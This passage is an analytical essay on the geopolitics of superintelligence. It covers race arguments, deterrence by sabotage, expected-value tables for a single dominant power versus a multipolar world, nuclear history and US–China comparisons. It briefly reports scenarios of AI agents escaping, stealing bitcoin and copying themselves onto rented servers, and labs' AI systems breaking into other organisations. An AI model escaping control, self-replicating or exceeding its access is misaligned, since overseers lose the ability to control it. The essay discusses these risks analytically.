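Aschenbrenner replies that the race will happen despite these dangers and that a dictatorship might win it. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of twenty or thirty years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

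Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and therefore trusts systems that allow experiments and correct their errors. This supports keeping dictators from winning, but it is also a reason to worry about American dominance, which would remove the correction that rivals provide.

In his view, a treaty would not solve the problem because a country could gain too much by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first country to break the rules could gain a huge advantage.

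His offer to China of non-interference and shared benefits would come only once China clearly could not win. By then China could no longer enforce the deal, so the offer would be hardest to believe. An earlier offer would be more credible, but Washington would have to make it while still unsure of winning and with less reason to think China would accept.

A 2024 essay by Dario Amodei proposes a larger role for allies. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and obstruct its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

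The other members of such a coalition could restrain the strongest one only if they controlled something it needed. If Washington owned all the best AI systems, the others could object to its decisions but not stop them.

Both men have developed their views since 2024. Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he still wanted democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from inside, but called for absolute limits on mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He also worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few people with a "finger on the button".

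In September, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate a slower pace and for the United States and China to cooperate. But Qian quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. He no longer emphasizes speed but still wants democracies to stay ahead, and his company, Anthropic, also maintains that they must lead.

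Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund. In a letter to investors in November 2026, he predicted that Anthropic's AI would automate 95 per cent of the company's research within a year, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*. The letter also describes "agent plagues", in which AI agents escape, steal bitcoin and rent servers to copy themselves onto. He evidently takes loss of control seriously, but he also stands to gain if Anthropic keeps growing. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* points out that the company is one of his fund's largest investments and that he is married to Amodei's chief of staff.

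Governments have largely ignored Aschenbrenner's political advice. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that the forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about political coalitions. He also finds that the United States has loosened export controls that Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten. This leaves the country with many of the risks of racing and less of the lead that Aschenbrenner thought would make them manageable.

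### What the critics reply

The physicist Max Tegmark criticised both proposals in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He calls the contest over AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He says most safety training teaches models not to say bad things, rather than not to *want* bad things.

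If he is right, the incentives differ from those in the earlier simple arms race. There, a state got 4 if it alone built the weapon and 3 if both states held back, so building was always better. Suppose AGI has only an even chance of staying under control, and both states get 0 if it does not. Building alone is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is less than 3. If the other state builds anyway, building too is still slightly better than holding back (0.5 × 1 = 0.5, instead of 0). Each state would hold back if it were sure the other would, and would otherwise build. A reader of Tegmark's post similarly argued that the winning move is "agreement" and that this is quite different from not playing.

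In this example, building alone is again the better choice if the chance of control is above 75 per cent. Much of the dispute between Tegmark and Aschenbrenner is therefore about how likely control is, and the rest is about how bad it would be if a dictatorship won.

Tegmark hopes that countries will restrict AGI out of self-interest, as they do unsafe drugs and aircraft, while still using AI tools that people can control. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why the Chinese state isn't already trying to slow AI research, given that it is very willing to suppress potential harms. Perhaps Chinese leaders think that loss of control is unlikely, or that China would suffer more by falling behind. In either case, self-interest may not be enough to restrain them or American leaders.

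Another objection is that a lead would not bring security even if the AI stayed under control. As one state grows stronger, others have more reason to combine against it. If a lead in AI won no more obedience than American hegemony did around 2000, the United States might have to threaten war to enforce safety standards abroad. A superintelligent army might be too strong for any combination of countries to resist, but that would give rivals more reason to attack before it existed.

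*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* adds that a government can hide a project more easily if it can restrict the movements and communications of the people working on it. Secret races therefore favour countries that care less about personal freedom. A democracy could instead limit the project to a handful of people, but that would concentrate power and make a coup easier.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the world that Aschenbrenner fears more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who blames this way of thinking for the twentieth century's failure to remove threats to humanity's existence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, companies have helped to spread the idea of a race by using competition with China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation.

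The companies profit from the argument that there is a race, but it could still be right. More importantly, Chinese policymakers have cared less about AGI than about putting AI to use, as Kyle Chan told Congress. If American warnings and chip restrictions persuade them that AGI will decide who rules the world, the United States will have helped to make China the opponent it was preparing for.

### Deterrence by sabotage

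In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for rivals to stop one another from seeking control. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project. It might first secretly corrupt a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. If each state expected this response, none would gain by making the bid.

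The plan tries to use the danger of a first strike to create stability. While it works, it also avoids the commitment problem, because nobody has to trust a promise from a state that has already won. The plan accompanies efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make each country less dependent on Taiwan for chips.

Critics doubt that states would know when to attack a rival's AI project. AI improves gradually and may offer no signal as clear as a missile launch, and a company could make a crucial advance by running better software in an ordinary data centre. A state might wait for clear evidence and act too late, or act on suspicion and attack a harmless project. Inspections would help, but a government trying to gain control would have good reason to refuse them.

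Sabotage may also only delay a project. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more than before. A country whose AI was improving quickly could repair the damage, spread its computers over many sites and use AI to defend its networks. The threat of sabotage might therefore weaken as the project became more dangerous.

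Carrying out the threat of sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, but sabotage might have to happen repeatedly to hold back a project. Each attack would hit the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders might not know whether data centres were the only target. Supporters can fairly answer that states would probably consider sabotage in any case, and that clear warnings are safer than surprise attacks. This is a good reason to agree on warnings and limits, but it does little to show that the arrangement would last for decades.

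Wang's public statements have changed considerably. In January 2025, he told Donald Trump in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer recounts. By November 2026, he was running AI at Meta and warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. He urged the industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

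### How much better a singleton would have to be

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* quantifies the choice that the leading AI project faces. In the paper, an outcome is "unipolar" if one nation gains a decisive advantage and uses it to control the future, and "multipolar" if no nation has such an advantage for the rest of the century. An existential catastrophe is the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

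| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the chance of catastrophe. According to the post, most of this risk comes from AI taking over while countries try to beat one another.

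If the unipolar outcome has value U, the multipolar outcome has value M, and catastrophe has value zero, then trying to gain control is worth U/4 on average and trying to keep a multipolar world is worth 3M/4. Trying to gain control is worth more only if U is more than three times M. The American official in the earlier example rated the two outcomes at 80 and 60, so for her, trying to gain control would be worth 20 and trying to keep a multipolar world would be worth 45. On her scale from 0 to 100, nobody who rated the multipolar outcome above 33 could justify trying to gain control, however highly they rated the unipolar one.

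U must also be an average over all the ways one government might rule. If the winner were equally likely to rule well (worth 90) or become a tyranny (worth 10), U would be 50.

These probabilities are one author's guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. In general, U/M has to exceed the probability that a multipolar attempt avoids catastrophe, divided by the probability that a unipolar attempt does.

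| Unipolar attempt avoids catastrophe | Multipolar attempt avoids catastrophe | U must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9 × M |
| 25% | 75% | 3 × M |
| 25% | 50% | 2 × M |
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 × M |
| 60% | 50% | 0.83 × M |

Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view that treaties are fragile and that a long lead makes AI safer might choose numbers like those in the last row. With those numbers, an attempt to gain control could be justified even if the singleton were slightly *worse* than a multipolar world.

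The calculation also assumes that every unipolar attempt that avoids catastrophe ends in a singleton. But the post describes how rivals might discover the project and force its owners to share it, or how the winner might give its power away. If half of the attempts that avoided catastrophe ended in a multipolar world, U would have to be more than five times M, because the same risk would produce a singleton only half as often.

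A more serious difficulty is that the probabilities may reflect the leaders' circumstances as much as their choice. Leaders are more likely to seek control when their rivals are hostile and the race is close, and those conditions are dangerous whatever the leaders do. A government in that position could not assume that cooperating would give it a three-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Suppose the leader thinks rule by a rival would be as bad as catastrophe, and there is an even chance that the rival will seek control if the leader holds back. The chance that holding back leads to an acceptable multipolar world then falls from 75 to 37.5 per cent, and U has to be only 1.5 times M for seeking control to be the better choice. Anything that lets the two governments check each other's intentions therefore changes the calculation for both.

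### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. Some officials still favoured preventive war after the monopoly ended. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke publicly in 1950 of starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

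The United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones they had once the controls were working.

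The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order by banning atomic weapons and destroying existing bombs before setting up any system of control. Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their country and abandon their own project while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan before they could check whether anyone else was building bombs. The negotiations failed, though Stalin was already pursuing a bomb with the help of spies and might not have accepted any plan that stopped him.

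The United States did not impose its rule partly out of moral restraint, but it also lacked the means. It had about 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and only a few aircraft could carry them. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the country surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans supplied the city by air rather than trying to force their way through on the ground. They also thought they had more time, because American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

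Aschenbrenner uses nuclear history as a model for what the United States should do with a lead in AI. He says the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for non-proliferation, and backed the system with its military power. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty came nearly two decades after the American nuclear monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped write it. The treaty is therefore a poor precedent for one country setting terms for its main rival, which the United States failed to do when it alone had the bomb.

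A lead in AI could be more useful for conquest than the American lead in nuclear weapons was. Having the bomb did not help the Americans invent better bombs faster, whereas AI can speed up its own development. OpenAI has argued that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Restraint was easier for Truman because he lacked the means for conquest. A future president would have them if AI could disarm an opponent and police its territory.

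An attempt to gain control would also be more dangerous today than in 1946. The Soviet Union could not have answered an American attack with nuclear weapons then, but China could now, and so could the United States if China were ahead. A state making the attempt today would also have to worry about whether it could control its own weapons, while American generals in the 1940s had to worry only about whether their bombs would reach the target.

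## How moral values change the comparison

People can agree about how likely each outcome is and still disagree about which world is better. The American official who rated a multipolar world at 60 and a singleton at 80 based those ratings partly on her moral judgments about how much better it would be for her values to shape the whole future than part of it, and how bad a future without them would be.

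### The same facts, three rankings

Suppose a singleton has a 40 per cent chance of sharing your values, and a multipolar world would certainly leave a quarter of its resources with people who share those values. A future governed entirely by your values is worth 1, and one in which they have no influence is worth 0.

If value rises in proportion to your share, the singleton is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40 and the multipolar world is worth 0.25. If value is the square root of your share, the multipolar world is worth 0.50, but the singleton is still worth 0.40, because the square roots of 1 and 0 are 1 and 0. If value is proportional again, but a singleton hostile to your values counts as −0.3, the singleton is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.3) = 0.22.

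| How you value a share of the future | Singleton | Multipolar world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 0.40 | 0.25 | Singleton |
| By its square root | 0.40 | 0.50 | Multipolar |
| In proportion, with a hostile singleton at −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Multipolar |

Some people want as much of a good as possible, such as a utilitarian who thinks that every extra happy life adds the same amount of value. For them, value rises in proportion to the share of resources used for that good. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls such views linear. Our descendants might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Someone with this view would also give up a guaranteed good society confined to our solar system for a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly perfect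 future, even with extinction as the other possible outcome, which many people find fanatical.

It is also hard for a ruler to share the values of someone with a linear view. Forethought argues that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all the others. A ruler who agreed with you about most things could therefore still use resources in ways that lose most of what you value. The same is true of most of your allies in a multipolar world, so both the 40 per cent and 25 per cent figures may be much too high.

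Valuing a share of the world by its square root suits someone who mainly wants a secure place in it. A religious community, for example, might want enough land and independence to bring up its children in the faith, and gain little from owning a second galaxy. If value is the share raised to the power a (0.5 for the square root), the multipolar world is better only when a is below about 0.66.

Surveys suggest that extra money loses its value to people faster than a square root implies. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimates this from hypothetical choices, using a measure of curvature on which a square root scores 0.5. The median estimates range from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the kind of choice. On any of these estimates, the sure quarter share is the better option. But people who care little about a second dinner may care just as much about a second galaxy of happy people as about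 the first, so these figures are weak evidence about how anyone should value the future.

Someone who thinks each additional good adds less value than the last may still have to act as if value were proportional to the amount of good. Suppose the value of the universe is the square root of all the good in it, and distant aliens already account for a million units. If humanity can add at most one more unit, controlling all of humanity's share raises the total value by 0.0005, and controlling a quarter of it raises the total by 0.000125, a quarter as much. The comparison again favors the singleton, because the square root is almost proportional over such a small change. To avoid this result, the person would have to value humanity's contribution separately from the rest of the universe.

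The negative value in the third case represents fear of very bad futures. A ruler could bring one about without hating anyone, for example by running his economy on conscious AI servants that suffered and ignoring them because they never complained. If the chance of a hostile singleton is 60 per cent, the multipolar world comes out better when such a singleton is valued below −0.25.

This case favours the multipolar world because it values the other three quarters of the resources at 0. If rivals used their shares as badly as a hostile singleton would, the multipolar world would be worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.025, and the singleton would be much better. The singleton is better even if rivals like this hold only slightly more than about 13 per cent of the resources outside your share. Fear of cruelty is therefore a reason to prefer a multipolar world only if most rivals would be less cruel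 than a single hostile ruler, perhaps because their victims could flee to a neighbour.

Some people also deny that happiness in one place makes up for suffering in another. They might think that there is a limit to how much good the future can contain, and that one good society around one star gets more than halfway there. They might also think that there is a limit to how bad suffering can make the future, and that one star system's worth gets more than halfway to that limit. Forethought points out that, on this view, a civilisation filling every reachable star would lose more than half its possible value if it contained one star system's worth of suffering.

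On this view, a huge multipolar world with one cruel power would reach both limits and be worth about 0, and so would a hostile singleton whose rulers and supporters lived well. A singleton would then be the better choice, since it has a 40 per cent chance of ending suffering everywhere. But if there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, a hostile singleton could be far worse than a multipolar world, and the same person might refuse the gamble.

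### Trade and threats

In the example, everyone in the multipolar world keeps what they start with. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that groups with different values could do much better by trading. A millionaire who badly wanted every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, two groups could each get nearly everything they wanted if people who wanted to live well near Earth took the Milky Way and utilitarians who did not mind where happy people lived took the other galaxies.

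If you begin with a quarter of all resources and trade nearby ones for distant ones until you hold 45 per cent of the total, the multipolar world is worth 0.45 to you, compared with 0.40 for the singleton, even if you want as much as possible. Groups could also trade because they differ in patience or willingness to take risks. Or they could share resources. If one group valued only bliss and another only wisdom, they could create people who were both blissful and wise.

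Trade helps less when each group wants as much as possible of a different, very specific thing. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. Either could make a better bargain with an environmentalist. Such competition might become more common as people get richer, because someone who already has everything he can use might still want more galaxies for monuments to himself. Wealth has not made people especially generous so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn in a year.

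A one-state singleton would make such trades less likely. If only a few people hold power, fewer values are represented, and a ruler who can take whatever he wants has little reason to trade for it. A singleton that divided power among many groups could allow trade and enforce contracts. Without a singleton, rivals would need another way to trust one another, though Forethought expects superintelligence to make reliable contracts possible between them too.

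Powers that can trade can also threaten one another. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

Even a few threats, if carried out, could cancel all the gains from trade. Suppose that after trading you hold 45 per cent of the world's resources, but rivals use 2 per cent to create suffering, which you weigh ten times as heavily as an equal amount of good. The multipolar world is then worth 0.45 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.25 to you, which makes the singleton the better option again.

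A government without rivals would have nobody to extort in this way, and it could stop its subjects from extorting one another. It might still cause suffering through cruelty or neglect, but not to gain an advantage in bargaining. Rivals could try to agree to ban extortion, though Forethought doubts that every group would accept such a system or that it would last. A ban on all threats would remove part of what keeps the world multipolar, because the United States and China each stay independent partly by threatening to destroy the other's cities. The ban would therefore have to forbid threats meant to extract concessions but allow those meant to prevent attack, and governments often disagree about which is which.

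### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

The comparison so far assumes a fixed 40 per cent chance that the singleton shares your values, but a ruler who started with bad values might later adopt better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a world dictator could work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it. If those readers are right, who gains control matters much less, as long as the ruler takes time to think before making anything permanent.

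This would happen generally only if most people with power reached the same moral view, that view was correct, and it changed what they did. Forethought thinks this is unlikely even under good conditions.

People from very different cultures agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty. Someone who valued only pleasure might then want to turn people into beings in constant bliss with hardly any wishes of their own. Someone who valued the satisfaction of people's wishes might think this had destroyed almost everything worthwhile. Small differences in values may matter more the further people pursue them, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

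People who grew up with modern values would naturally see a trend towards those values as progress, so the worldwide ban on slavery and the rights women have gained in most countries may not show that societies tend to improve their values. Forethought suggests that if China had industrialised first, people might now be less individualistic and consider themselves wiser for it. Past progress also depended heavily on people demanding better treatment for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do that, and people could design AI servants that never wanted to.

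Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and point out bad reasoning. This would settle some disputes, such as those over whether legal euthanasia leads to abuse. But a ruler would choose his advisers, and politicians tend to choose people who share their outlook. He might ask how to make his country great without asking whether that was the right aim. He might also reject a conclusion he would have reached after a million years of thought, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would have struggled to see why online privacy mattered.

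Whether there is a moral truth to discover matters less than one might expect. If there is one, as moral realists believe, different rulers could all discover it but might find it so strange or demanding that they refused to act on it. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't do so. If there is no moral truth, there is no correct answer for rulers to converge on. Even two utilitarians might disagree forever about which experiences were best, or what size of mind could have them most efficiently.

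MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value on average. As he considered these arguments, he raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on between 5 and 10. He and Moorhouse put most of their hope in a minority finding the right values and trading with everyone else, which would require some of that minority to have power.

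Forethought finds both broad agreement and almost no agreement after enough thought more plausible than agreement only within a particular group. Many people take this middle position, expecting humans to agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Others expect agreement only among people of their own nation or religion. Any arguments or experiences powerful enough to bring different minds to the same view should work on Chinese officials as well as American ones. If none exist, a shared nationality would hardly be enough to make two people agree about the best use of a galaxy.

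This weakens the argument that you should want your own country to win because it would eventually share your deepest values. It weakens the case much less for people with modest aims. An American who wants to practise her religion and criticise the government only needs the president to let her do so, even if he disagrees with her about population ethics.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that uncertainty about values is not a good reason for an individual to seek power. Suppose people will reach almost no agreement about values, and you hold a billionth of the world's power. Increasing your share a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by less than a millionth of what total control would bring. You could probably do more good by assuming that broad agreement is possible and helping humanity survive long enough to reach it.

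This argument is much weaker for a superpower. A government with a quarter of the world's power would only need to quadruple it to have all of it. If reflection doesn't lead toward any particular values, and the government wants as much as possible, it could gain a great deal by winning. It would need other reasons to hold back, such as the risk of war or doubts about its right to rule.

Pluralism is useful mainly when nobody yet knows the right values. Suppose five independent societies each have a 10 per cent chance of making an important moral discovery, and the others will copy whichever one makes it. The chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one society. The advantage is smaller if all five read the same books or ask copies of the same AI for advice. It disappears if the others do not recognise the discovery as an improvement.

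A singleton could keep this variety within its borders and give people more time to think, but only for as long as its government chose to. Even a democratic singleton could suppress good ideas, because a majority might ban something it cared little about, even if a minority valued it above everything else.

### American or Chinese control

Someone can think that an American singleton would be better than a Chinese one without wanting either. Suppose you see a 40 per cent chance that the US government would share your values and a 20 per cent chance that the Chinese government would, while in a multipolar world your values would be sure to govern a quarter of the world. If you want your values to govern as much of the world as possible on average, you would choose the American singleton over the multipolar world, and the multipolar world over the Chinese singleton. If you want your values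 to have a secure place, you would choose the multipolar world over both. Most arguments about the two countries compare them only with each other, not with a multipolar world.

A utilitarian who prefers American control might still concede that the average person could live fairly well if the Chinese Communist Party controlled the world. She might expect nearly everyone in the distant future to be culturally Han Chinese, because the party would have assimilated minorities, perhaps brutally, or left them out when it settled space. The persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would then affect only a tiny fraction of all the people who ever lived. Leaders who knew that nobody could overthrow them might allow more criticism. Superintelligence might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid another disaster like the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to tens of millions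 of famine deaths.

She objects that such a future would miss the chance to become much better. She thinks most recent progress in the treatment of women, minorities and animals began in the West, and that liberal societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. If there is a moral truth, it is probably unlike any current ideology, including Xi Jinping's. She blames the party rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

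Her concessions to China rest on hopeful guesses. Security did not make Stalin less cruel, and freedom of speech is worth much less if it cannot change anything. Someone who thinks persecution is wrong whatever its effect on total welfare would also not discount it just because trillions of other people will live later.

Her case for the West also has problems. Western countries have produced the moral philosophy she admires, but also religious movements that teach eternal punishment, and critics worry about what people with such beliefs would do with superintelligence. However, in an online survey of more than a thousand people, about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently supported making some people suffer unbearable pain for ever, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. Surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, and more of the Chinese participants may have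 answered carelessly. Still, even the lower figure is alarming for anyone who would trust a superpower with the whole future because of its people's beliefs.

American pluralism might also not survive AGI. If every office and factory ran on copies of one AI system, much of the variety in how people think and work could disappear under either government. Or the West might split into groups with their own AI-run territories or space colonies, some far more oppressive than any present state. A utilitarian who wants moral experiments might accept that risk, but someone who fears very bad futures might prefer a central authority that could stop them.

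*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion, opens with a post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese. The writer complains that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI's Sam Altman seem to assume without argument that AGI serving the US government would be better than AGI serving the Chinese Communist Party, and asks whether anyone has justified this.

Several people answered that the United States has more ways to notice and correct mistakes. It has a free press, independent courts and organisations that criticise the government, whereas Chinese officials suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. One sceptic replied that the leading AI laboratories publish little in either country. But reporters and employees can expose a laboratory in the United States, and American laboratories have published reports about their own systems breaking into other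 organisations.

Elections give Americans another way to change course. If AGI took away most people's jobs, voters could choose a government that shared the wealth, even if the present one had no such plans. China changed just as dramatically, but only after Mao died and a different group of party leaders took over. Elections help only if they come before the dominant state's choices become permanent, and the next American president takes office in January 2029.

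Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* disagreed about which government would distribute the wealth from AGI more equally. Some expected China to, because the American economy has done so much for the very rich and the Communist Party keeps its own capitalists under control. Others pointed out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that in economic slumps China has preferred to subsidise industry rather than households. But Xi has also campaigned against inequality and extreme poverty, so his record supports both predictions.

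One reply distinguishes values that a government thinks right for everyone from values that it thinks right only for its own people. Americans who believe in universal rights have a reason to care about a stranger in Nepal, but also to impose their system on her. A Chinese government that thought its traditions suited only China might leave Nepal alone, or might not care what happened there. Someone who wants a secure place could be safer with an indifferent power than with one that cares, as long as the indifferent power did not want Nepal's land.

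A fair comparison of American and Chinese values would compare Xi with Trump, or one public with the other. People often compare the generosity and tolerance of the American public with Xi's repression instead. One commenter cited a 2011 analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used surveys from 87 countries to study support for personal autonomy, equality between the sexes and free expression. According to the commenter, Japan scored above the United States and Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West was no longer significant once Welzel controlled for education and access to knowledge. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese people could never want a liberal society, but it is little evidence of what the Communist Party would do.

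People's values also differ within each country. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, let anyone download its models, while some of the most secretive laboratories are American. These differences might not average out even in a large AI project, because its staff are not a random sample of the population. Control by the US government might in practice mean control by a president, a few security officials or the head of a company, and each could have quite different values.

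Several participants in the discussion asked for whom Chinese control would be worse. Americans would probably be better off under an American singleton, and so might citizens of allied countries, though that is less certain than it was a few years ago. The answer is less obvious for someone in Nigeria. She might give each government a 15 per cent chance of sharing her values, but expect people who shared them to control only 3 per cent of a multipolar world dominated by stronger powers. If she wanted her values to have as much influence as possible, she would prefer either singleton. If she mainly wanted them to have a secure place, she might value a share of the world by its square root. The 3 per cent share would then be worth about 0.17, compared with 0.15 for either singleton, and she would slightly prefer the multipolar world. A multipolar world is most attractive to people whose values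 already have the support of a strong state.

### Whether the record predicts conduct without rivals

Applying the same tests to both governments gives a more mixed result than supporters of either might expect.

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can people vote out their leaders? | Yes, at regular national elections | No, party leaders choose their successors |
| Can critics publish? | Yes, with strong legal protection | Only within limits that censors enforce |
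| How has it treated people in its custody? | It has held men at Guantánamo Bay for years without trial | It has detained Uyghurs in Xinjiang on a far larger scale |
| How has it used force abroad? | Often, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003 | Less often, with its last major war against Vietnam in 1979 |
| How does it share wealth? | Large public pensions, but millions of people without health insurance | Basic health insurance for nearly everyone, but tiny pensions for farmers |
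| How does it protect farm animals? | The main federal animal welfare law leaves out animals raised for food | It has no general national law on animal welfare |

The United States has a clear advantage in the first two rows. These matter most to someone who expects the first ruler to make serious moral mistakes, since they affect whether anyone can point out those mistakes and correct them. The advantage would shrink if a president could use AI to replace the officials and soldiers who now limit his power. The other rows give foreigners much less reason to trust either government. China's restraint abroad may partly reflect weakness, since for most of the years since 1979 it could not have fought a distant war against serious opposition.

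All of this behaviour took place in a world with rivals. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation helped Soviet propaganda. American foreign aid roughly halved as a share of national income during the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Both cases suggest that some of America's better conduct depended on having an opponent. But rivalry also encouraged some of its worst conduct. In 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected government, partly out of fear of communism. Without rivals, the United States might have less reason to either help poor countries or interfere with them.

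The same uncertainty applies to China. Its leaders studied the Soviet collapse closely and often blame foreign powers for unrest at home. If they are repressive mainly because they are afraid, they might relax once no foreign power could threaten them. If they think the party should guide people's thoughts whether or not it is threatened, victory would remove one of the few reasons they have to compromise.

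The best evidence may be how each government has treated people who could not make it keep its promises. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty, but it took the land in 1877, after the discovery of gold there. China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for fifty years after 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a security law under which the authorities jailed many opposition leaders. Britain could do little except protest and offer visas.

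In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux were owed compensation, which they have refused because they want the land. American institutions could admit a wrong, but only after a century, and they did not return the land. The United States also gave up control of Japan in 1952, less than seven years after defeating it. That is a better sign, although it wanted a strong ally against the Soviet Union and kept its military bases there.

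None of these cases involved a government without rivals, so they don't support confident predictions about one. Suppose today's record suggests a 40 per cent chance that an American singleton would share your values and a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese one would. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that this record is a good guide, and you would otherwise give both governments 30 per cent, the estimates become 35 and 25 per cent. Someone who wants as much of the world as possible to reflect their values would still prefer the American singleton to a quarter share of a multipolar world, but would now be indifferent between that share and a Chinese singleton.

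## Disagreement over who should hold power

Many people would deny that the United States or China had any right to rule people abroad, even if they were certain that it would govern the world well. In the same way, a neighbour has no right to take over your bank account, even if they would manage your savings better than you do. Others think that governments earn the right to rule through what they do for people, and that a good enough world ruler would have earned it too.

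### Good results and the right to rule

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a qualified version of the view that results can give a right to rule. He argued that an authority is legitimate when people act better on their own reasons by following its orders than by deciding for themselves. Pilots, for example, obey air traffic controllers because a controller can see planes that they can't. A singleton that prevented nuclear war could claim authority over missiles on the same grounds, but not easily over whom people marry or what they worship, because Raz accepted that in some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly.

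Rulers also tend to judge their own results generously. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them. Indians had no say in what counted as improvement or when they had improved enough. If one state controlled the world, everyone outside that state would be in the same position.

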